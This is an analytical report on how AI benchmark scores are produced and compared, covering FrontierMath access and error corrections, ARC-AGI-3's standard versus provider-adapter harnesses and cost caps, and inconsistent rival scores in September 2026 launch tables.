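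The best evidence is for computing power. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented the 25%, he said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning o3 used an unusual amount of computation on each problem. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later found. OpenAI had therefore disclosed that the result depended on the settings, but the higher figure got the attention. Chen compared it with rivals' scores of under 2%, which Epoch AI had measured under its own limits. Those limits may have been tight for o3 too. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models to read and write ten times as much text per problem, about a million tokens (short chunks of text), because they kept reaching the old limit.

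The model had also changed. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed. In independent testing, the ARC Prize Foundation found the released o3 much weaker at abstract reasoning than the December preview, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. That result does not show how much the change lowered o3's FrontierMath score, because FrontierMath is a different kind of test.

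The difference in problem sets cannot explain the whole gap. OpenAI seems to have used 180 problems, so a score of 25% would mean 45 solved. Epoch AI used 290, so a score of 10% means 29 solved. If all 180 problems were still among the 290, the released o3 solved at most 29 of them, or 16%. Epoch AI had moved ten problems to a public set, but even if all ten came from the 180 and o3 would have solved every one, the total would be at most 39, still below 45.

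OpenAI's privileged access is the weakest explanation for the gap, because OpenAI had that access for both versions. If o3 had memorised the solutions, the released model should have scored well above 10% on problems whose solutions OpenAI mostly held. The access could still have helped the December run more subtly, for instance if OpenAI chose a harness that suited these problems. To rule this out, Epoch AI would have had to test the December version, rather than the different one OpenAI later released, on a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in January 2025 that this set was still in development and that Epoch AI could not yet vouch for the 25%, although he personally believed it.

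More computing power and a changed model are therefore enough to explain the gap, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

### Scores on problems OpenAI had not seen

Epoch AI later split the scores of two newer OpenAI models between problems the company could see and problems it could not. The original 300 problems make up Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, which OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI has made 12 of the 350 problems public and normally reports scores on the rest.

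Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld both the problems and the solutions for the other 20, though it had originally planned to withhold only the solutions. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

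| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, they should have done much better on the problems in the first column, but they did worse on those in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points in either direction. The comparison would probably reveal large-scale memorisation, but it could miss an advantage of five or ten points, which is often large enough to change a ranking.

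The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which would hide any benefit from access. Epoch AI could check this by splitting a rival's scores the same way, since no other AI company has seen either group of problems. Neither announcement included this comparison.

### Wrong problems and a second version

While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one, it corrected the grader and regraded stored answers. For the other, it corrected the problem and reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only OpenAI's models gained, although Epoch AI applied the correction to other companies' models too. It had found the faults by studying the leading model's answers, much as Anthropic found faults in τ-bench by studying Claude's.

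On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share with errors rose to 42%. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Both of o3's scores therefore came from a test with many faulty problems, and neither can be compared directly with a score on the new version. Epoch AI makes that comparison less likely by keeping the old results on a separate page labelled "v1, old". The errors could also help detect memorisation, because a model that had learned the solutions would tend to repeat the wrong answers, while one that worked the problems out would not. Epoch AI has the stored model answers needed for this check, at least from its own runs.

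The top reported score on the corrected Tier 4 is already close to the maximum. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that a rival's FrontierMath score in the same launch table changed after publication. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the test.

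### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. That June, its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the test or by letting any company use it for a fee. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. These commitments did not change the existing contract, and they came too late for Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned.

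Epoch AI still accepts money from companies it tests, but it now discloses this beside the result. In July 2025, xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, partly because 8 of the 48 problems ran into connection errors, which Epoch AI generally counted as failures. A sponsor would not have wanted that score, but one case can't establish that payment never affects results.

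A newer Epoch AI test makes privileged access much less valuable. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. No solutions existed for a sponsor to see when Epoch AI chose the problems. They are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, so nobody has to trust the company that produced the proof. A company could still practise on the problems before an official run. The fixed budget addresses the other weakness of the o3 comparison, where one side may have spent far more on each problem.

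In October 2026 Epoch AI also began auditing other organisations' benchmarks and publishing verdicts on their quality, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. Its experience with FrontierMath is a reason to want such audits, since the corrected version appeared just over 19 months after the paper was published.

### Tests that companies own outright

Outsiders can at least see a FrontierMath result from someone other than OpenAI. Epoch AI also publishes its instructions to the model, its limits, a list of changes and full records of runs on the public problems. Some coding companies, by contrast, now advertise scores on tests that they wrote, own and run.

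When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it included results from a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)". GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 68.5%. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. Outsiders therefore can't verify either score. Anthropic similarly compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its own previous model on an internal coding test, but neither company used its private test to claim a lead over a rival.

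Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, led its May announcement of the Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench. It labelled the test "v3.1 (Harder Tasks)", so readers can tell if a later score comes from a different version. Ganhotra objects that readers cannot inspect the tasks or reproduce the score.

Cognition, the maker of Devin, has been more open about how it grades its FrontierCode test. It published the original method and later a post about version 1.1, which changed the rubric (the criteria for judging a solution). *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast about benchmark cheating, links to both. An outsider can compare the two sets of rules and avoid mixing scores from different versions. Finding out whether the new rubric favoured any particular agent would require grading the same stored solutions under both.

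Private test tasks that never appear online are unlikely to enter a model's training data by accident, and a company can write them to resemble its customers' work. But the product's developers may see the score every day while they are improving the product. A company could keep the tasks secret and still let an outside evaluator run them on the company's model and several rivals, which would show whether the advertised gain is larger than the variation between runs.

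### Firms that sell training data and rank the buyers

Companies that write hard test problems often have the same skills and staff as companies that sell training data. Scale AI, which runs SWE-Bench Pro, and Careerflow, which grades browser agents, are both in the data business. Such a firm has a reason not to embarrass a large customer. Even if it treats every customer alike, it may also gain from a test that exposes weaknesses its own data could fix.

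Test tasks can resemble training exercises even if none of them leak. If the same experts write both, using similar instructions, a model trained on the exercises may improve more on the test than at the work in general. A held-out set gives little protection, because the hidden tasks have the same style as the exercises. Only developers who bought the exercises would gain, so a ranking could shift towards the firm's customers even if nobody intended it. The faults that reviewers found in SWE-Bench Pro do not obviously favour Scale AI's customers, but they would not show this kind of resemblance either.

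Epoch AI was in a similar position when it delivered 300 problems with solutions to OpenAI, except that OpenAI had agreed to use them only for testing. By June 2025 Besiroglu and three other employees had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for training AI to automate work. Their departure is not evidence against any FrontierMath score, but a disclosure that covers only who paid for a benchmark would not reveal such ties to the data business. A data seller that publishes a ranking should therefore also disclose which of the ranked companies buy its data and whether the same people produce the data and the ranking.

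## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, writes its own test problems, keeps most of them private and runs the leading models itself. No company has the kind of access to these problems that OpenAI has to FrontierMath's. Nonetheless, on 2 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features.

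### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each a series of levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Of these games, 25 are public. ARC Prize scores commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which are unpublished but pass through the computers of the companies whose models play them. It reserves the other 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

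The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level it completes, the model earns

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. Only moves in the game count, so the model can think for as long as it likes between them. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all the games.

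Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. On the first level of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took 136 actions and its successor, Opus 4.8, took 24, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That difference can multiply the level's score by up to 32.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A model that finished at that point would have earned only 4% for the level, so ARC Prize considers the loss negligible. But a stopped model also forfeits all the later levels, which are worth more.

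When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. Less than three weeks later, on 14 April, ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median player, raised the cap from 100% to 115% of human efficiency, and updated 15 games, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). An easier baseline raises scores. For example, if the baseline for a level goes from 10 actions to 15, the score of a model that needs 100 actions rises from 1% to 2.25%.

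The order of the models changed too. In the launch scores reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. In ARC Prize's paper of 20 April, Opus 4.6 is first with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. Differences this small mean very little, and since every model scored below 1%, the change in the human baseline can hardly have favoured anyone. It matters more for later comparisons between AI and people, which now use a typical player rather than a very good one.

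### The rule against custom harnesses

ARC Prize already knew how much test conditions could change a score. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test with static puzzles, within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, gave both figures in a statement that Willison (2024) reposted. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the weaker version OpenAI released four months after the preview scored only 3.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and that runs with more computing power mostly failed or timed out.

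For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize decided to give every model the same short prompt and no custom harness. It wanted to measure how well a model handles a new problem, and a harness written for the test would add its programmers' intelligence to the result. Researchers at Duke University had built such a harness to target three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the full public set. On one version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both times.

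ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on games its builders know does not carry over to new ones, and The Decoder called TR87 a known game. But TR87 is not among the three games the builders targeted, according to the paper, and they had no access to the full public set at the time. If TR87 was new to them, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. That result suggests the harness is unreliable, but it supports ARC Prize's conclusion less strongly than ARC Prize suggests.

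Outsiders soon built harnesses that did far better. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or a higher setting and kept the better result, which raises the total. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result with Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. ARC Prize has a separate community leaderboard for such results and does not verify most of them.

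The rule can keep out harnesses, which ARC Prize controls, but not training. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt had not specified the colours. Its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. A company could also train a model on thousands of invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize would see only that the model played better. To make such training less useful, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones.

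### What the standard harness forgot

The shared prompt suited some models better than others. It ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Most models wrote out their reasoning in their replies, which gave them notes for the next move. GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, such as "ACTION1", and so had no notes. On 1 June ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invites a model to pass information forward. It did not retest the six models already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

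OpenAI found a larger handicap in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% early that month, and Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. On the next move, Sol could see its earlier actions and any brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold no more than about 42 grids.

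OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary, so the model keeps what it learned early in a game. With both settings on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

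Chollet largely accepted the criticism. In his reply, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but said general settings that any customer can switch on were fair. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies that use different settings, but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost were clearly reported.

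The Decoder's headline claim is doubtful because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have reached about 22% on the semi-private games. However, The Decoder mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the official comparison put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

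### The two official conditions

In September ARC Prize made both approaches official. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, these features condense long conversations and keep the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize cannot read.

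ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both harnesses on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
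| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every reasoning level. On games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

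In the bottom row, Astra oddly did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as it did with a little. This may be because a model that can't think privately thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting thinks privately and loses that thinking. The adapter's 96.7% in the same row is also odd. If Astra does no private reasoning with reasoning turned off, the adapter has none to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize does not break the gain down, so both explanations are guesses.

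ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, fight and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize excluded the PRO-LONG results from the comparison with people because its human testers had no computer to program.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% do not belong together

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many readers then saw this number beside Sol's 7.8%. The comparison suggests a nearly thirteenfold improvement in under two months, but ARC Prize had measured Sol with the standard harness. The technology site TNW had printed the comparison itself, as it admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

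With the standard harness at maximum effort, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold improvement. Astra's score rose to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness, which accounts for 37 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%. A small change in conditions may also have contributed to the other 55 points. In July, by OpenAI's account, the harness eventually deleted old messages, whereas in September ARC Prize described a model's notes as lasting throughout a game.

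TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the older Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games after OpenAI switched on similar features. If the harness alone explained Astra's score, Sol should also have come close to 100%. How much credit each gets depends on whether the model or the harness is added first, and the calculation with the harness first would require a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter.

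The 99.9% was also the best of six runs with the adapter. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the result at maximum effort, and that OpenAI changed several other figures on the page after publication. ARC Prize's table does list the 99.9%, at "high" effort. But the six adapter scores differ by only about three points and do not rise steadily with effort, so the difference between "high" and "max" may be little more than luck.

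ARC Prize promised to label the two conditions clearly, and its Astra post does, but its *Results* page doesn't mention the harness. The page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, so Sol's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16% appear in the same column as Astra's 99.95%. Anyone who copies numbers from that column will repeat the comparison that TNW retracted. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, so a closer match is Astra's 54.8% at high effort with the standard harness, although the two companies may define "high" differently.

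### A ranking that reverses

By November, which company was ahead depended on the harness. The Results page lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). OpenAI could therefore advertise a lead of about two points and Anthropic a lead of almost nine, both using scores from the same independent tester.

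Neither lead is very secure. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so OpenAI's lead is little more than one game and Anthropic's is almost five. Anthropic's lead looks more secure, but scores with the standard harness also seem to vary more, judging by the strange order of Astra's results at low effort and no effort.

The condition that vendors prefer now barely separates the best models. On the Results page, six releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score between 96% and 100% under it. Scores on the standard harness still have room to rise, so it is more useful for ranking these models, though its difficulty alone does not make it fairer.

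### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a like-for-like comparison. Every model gets the same information through the same interface and has to select for itself what to write down, so no company can raise its score by improving the software around its model. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions, since ordinary people solve the games without training or tools.

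But a common interface can still favour some models. The early prompt unintentionally favoured models that show their reasoning over those that keep it hidden. The standard harness also makes the comparison with people awkward, because it discards a model's hidden reasoning between moves. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. In this respect, the adapter is closer to the conditions people played under.

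The adapter is also closer to what customers buy. OpenAI recommends the same settings to developers and uses them in its own products. A company choosing a model for long tasks has little reason to care how it performs without its memory. The March paper predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up behind the model's interface, as step-by-step reasoning had. It also allowed models to use hidden tools behind that interface. By that logic, the memory features count as part of the model once a vendor has built them into its service.

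The main objection to the adapter is that outsiders can't see what it does. ARC Prize can read the notes a model writes with the standard harness, but not the reasoning that Astra carries from move to move. With a different adapter for each company, a buyer also can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or better memory software. This matters mainly to buyers who plan to put the model into their own harness rather than use the two together.

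Chollet's test of fairness is that nobody developed the settings for ARC-AGI-3. This was easy to check in July because OpenAI already used them elsewhere, but it will be harder to check for the next version. OpenAI now knows that memory features can triple its score on a famous benchmark, and its engineers may well test each new version of compaction on the public games. Compaction could then end up suiting such games unusually well, even if nothing in it refers to them. ARC Prize could borrow SPEC's approach to compilers and ask for evidence that a memory feature also helps on other long tasks.

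Reporting both scores, as SPEC does with baseline and peak, is better than choosing one. The gap between them was 37 points for the first Astra, about 30 for GPT-6.2 and about 19 for Fable 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic's model depends less on its maker's memory features. Unlike SPEC, ARC Prize has not made the plainer score compulsory. It wrote in September that it will report both conditions, but its *Official Testing Policy* states only that it "may" do so, and the Results page shows only one.

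### Donors, single runs and the $10,000 cap

AI companies help pay for the test. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs towards more and better games, the software to run them, and wider access for researchers. Under its policy, donors get no early access to private games and no say in what ARC Prize tests, how it tests or when it publishes. It discloses all donors, which Epoch AI could not do at first with FrontierMath.

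ARC Prize's board members and staff have to declare shares, advisory roles and past or prospective jobs at any lab whose models the foundation tests, and to stay out of decisions about that lab. These rules address personal interests, but they can't address the foundation's own interest in keeping five donors happy, because it can't recuse itself from its own test. Three professors review the policy as a whole but do not check each result.

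ARC Prize depends on the labs in other ways. To publish results on launch day, it needs access to a model beforehand, and the lab decides how early to grant that access. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 at only one effort level because the testing window was short, while Astra got twelve full runs. It also has to send the semi-private games through the labs' computers. The labs agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time.

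ARC Prize checks for leaks by watching the gap between public and semi-private scores, but the gap is hard to interpret because its documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. The March paper and the June announcement both describe the public games as easier, which fits Opus 4.8's scores of 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. In its current policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Performance may have shifted as models improved, but a model that had seen the semi-private games would also do better on them.

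By policy, each published score comes from a single run, whereas SPEC requires two or three. Repeating a run of ARC-AGI-3 costs far more than repeating a processor test, but the money spent on Astra could have funded a better estimate of the noise. Since effort barely affected the adapter scores, three runs at one effort level would probably have been more informative than single runs at six. TNW also noticed that Chollet gave Astra's standard score as 66% in a post, while the published table lists 62.7%.

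Astra's runs seem to conflict with the policy on cost, which sets a limit of $10,000 per run and states that no semi-private run can exceed it. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also state that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791 each and about $359,000 in total. Three months earlier, ARC Prize had decided against spending $40,000 to retest six models under the corrected prompt.

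Part of the explanation may be that ARC Prize calculates costs at retail prices. Its policy lets it accept free credits from the labs, so its own bill may have been much smaller. It does not state who paid for the Astra runs. Free credits would not remove the problem, because the policy limits the cost of a run regardless of who pays. They could make it worse if a lab that donates more credits gets every setting tested while one that donates fewer gets a single run.

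When Opus 4.8 went slightly over the spending cap in June, ARC Prize said it would impose a hard maximum for each game. If it enforced that maximum on Sol and Opus 5 in July but not on Astra in September, Astra's lead over them partly reflects its freedom to spend more, even with the standard harness. The score counts a model's moves but not its thinking, so spending more on thinking can improve the moves without a penalty. Astra cost about $342 per game when it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

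ARC Prize had good reason to make an exception, because strict enforcement would have left the year's most discussed result without an official score. But it handled the same problem better in December 2024, when it reported o3's score within the $10,000 limit alongside the score from the far more expensive run. For ARC-AGI-3, $10,000 over 55 games is about $180 per game. ARC Prize records every run move by move, so it should be able to work out how far Astra had got in each game when its spending reached that amount.

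## The launch tables of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model and published a table comparing it with its rivals. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 the next day, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out the same week. Some models had different scores on the same benchmarks from one table to another.

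ARC Prize had run every model itself. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) showed from the four companies' method notes that they mostly ran their own models and took many of their rivals' scores from elsewhere. Google used the scores its rivals had reported for themselves unless it stated otherwise. Meta used its own runs, public leaderboards and other vendors' announcements. OpenAI named fewer of its sources, but its row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeated four scores exactly as Anthropic had published them.

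Marie does not object to copying as such, provided that the conditions match. The difficulty is finding out whether they do.

### Two leaders on DeepSWE

DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks, written from scratch to limit contamination and graded by hidden tests. The scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page, OpenAI's launch page, and a copy of Google's table in Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*.

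| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.7% | – | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | – | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | – | – | 67.4% |

Meta and OpenAI each put their own new model first because neither company's table includes the other's new model. Meta published first and had no score for OpenAI's Astra to include. OpenAI could in principle have added Meta's 75.4%, which would have put Astra second, but it had very little time to do so.

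Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so Muse Spark leads Astra by one and a half tasks. Anthropic advises scepticism about gaps smaller than three points, and the top five models are within 2.7 points of one another. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* nonetheless claims that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE, although the model leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about one task.

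According to Marie, Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard. The small differences between the columns may be due to rounding. If Meta rounded 73.7% and 72.7% to whole numbers, it would get its 74.0% for Opus 5 and 73.0% for Sol. Google also lists 74.0% for Opus 5, which puts its own model, Gemini, 0.3 points behind, but it doesn't list 73.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's table, Gemini is 0.1 points ahead of Opus 5.

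Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, about seven tasks below the older Opus 5. The score is Anthropic's own average over five runs. When Anthropic read the failed attempts, it found that the hidden tests often accepted only one particular solution and rejected others that were equally valid or more thorough. OpenAI had found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic did not adjust the score, and it does not say how many tasks were affected, so the fault may explain all of the gap or very little.

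Anthropic left DeepSWE out of the summary table in its report. The table includes SWE-Bench Pro, where Fable 5.1 has 81.2% and Sol has 64.6%, although two months earlier OpenAI had judged about 30% of that test broken. (The toolmaker Morph had found no Pro score for Fable 5.1, but the report contains one.) Fable 5.1 trails Sol by five points on DeepSWE, so someone who read only the summary would miss that result. The summary does include other results unfavorable to Fable 5.1, with Sol ahead on ARC-AGI-2 and some older Claude models ahead on other tests.

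### Three scores for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks, each with several checkpoints. The agent works on a Linux desktop, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while the strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. Three of the companies published different partial scores for Opus 5.

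| Published by | Opus 5 | Company's new model | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 77.9% (Fable 5.1) | August release with later fixes, some reported by Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | 72.6% (Astra) | August release, only tasks that work offline |
| Meta | 68.3% | 66.9% (Muse Spark 1.3) | Not stated |

Anthropic had reported faults in the tasks' setup and grading scripts to the test's creators. It then ran Fable 5.1 and reran two older Claude models with the corrections. It warned that the new results replaced its earlier figures for Opus 5 and were not comparable with scores from earlier releases. Anthropic left Sol's cell blank, so its table does not mix versions.

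Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement and printed it beside Gemini's score, as Marie notes. According to Tabbit's description of the table, Google marked its row as a partial score "with batch tool enabled". Anthropic doesn't mention that tool in its account of the Opus 5 run, so the two scores may have come from different conditions as well as different versions of the tasks. If Google tested Gemini without Anthropic's fixes, the copied score made Gemini look worse by comparison.

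OpenAI expressly declined to use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading, and instead used an Opus 5 score that the test's creators had reproduced for their official leaderboard. This choice was sound because Astra had not run on the modified version, but it also decided who came first, since Opus 5's 75.4% on that version would have beaten Astra's 72.6%. On BenchCAD, a test of designing mechanical parts, OpenAI accepted Claude scores that included three changes by Anthropic and disclosed this in a footnote. Astra still led. BenchCAD's creators had already adopted two of the three changes, which is an innocent explanation for the different treatment.

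Meta's figure is probably lower because it comes from an older version of the test. Meta also lists a lower score for Sol (62.7%) than OpenAI does (65.7%), as one would expect if the versions differed. Meta may have copied the Opus 5 result that Anthropic has since replaced, but Meta's page doesn't give a source.

The choice affected which model led on strict scores. Meta's table gives Muse Spark 32.0% and Opus 5 31.4%, but Anthropic's rerun gave Opus 5 39.6%. Using Anthropic's number would have put Muse Spark clearly behind, although the comparison would then have mixed two versions.

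### AutomationBench with and without partial credit

The gap is much wider on AutomationBench, in which an agent handles business tasks such as updating customer records across several simulated applications. Anthropic and OpenAI both list 26.9% for Opus 5. Meta lists 50.3%, just ahead of its own model's 49.6%. (Meta's launch card had 49.4%, according to Tenten.)

The 26.9% comes from the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, kept by Zapier, the software company that created the test. It uses private tasks and counts a task as done only if every required condition holds at the end. Zapier also publishes 600 tasks for research and calculates the share of conditions met, but neither counts toward the official score. Repeated runs usually differ by less than 1%, so luck can't explain a gap of 23 points.

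Partial credit could explain Meta's scores for Opus 5 and Sol. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models on 657 private tasks and scored them by the share of objectives they completed without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5 got 48.6%, compared with about 17% on Zapier's strict leaderboard. Meta's scores for Opus 5 and Sol are in the same range as the partial-credit scores. But Meta may instead have used the public tasks or a different harness, and its page does not describe the scoring.

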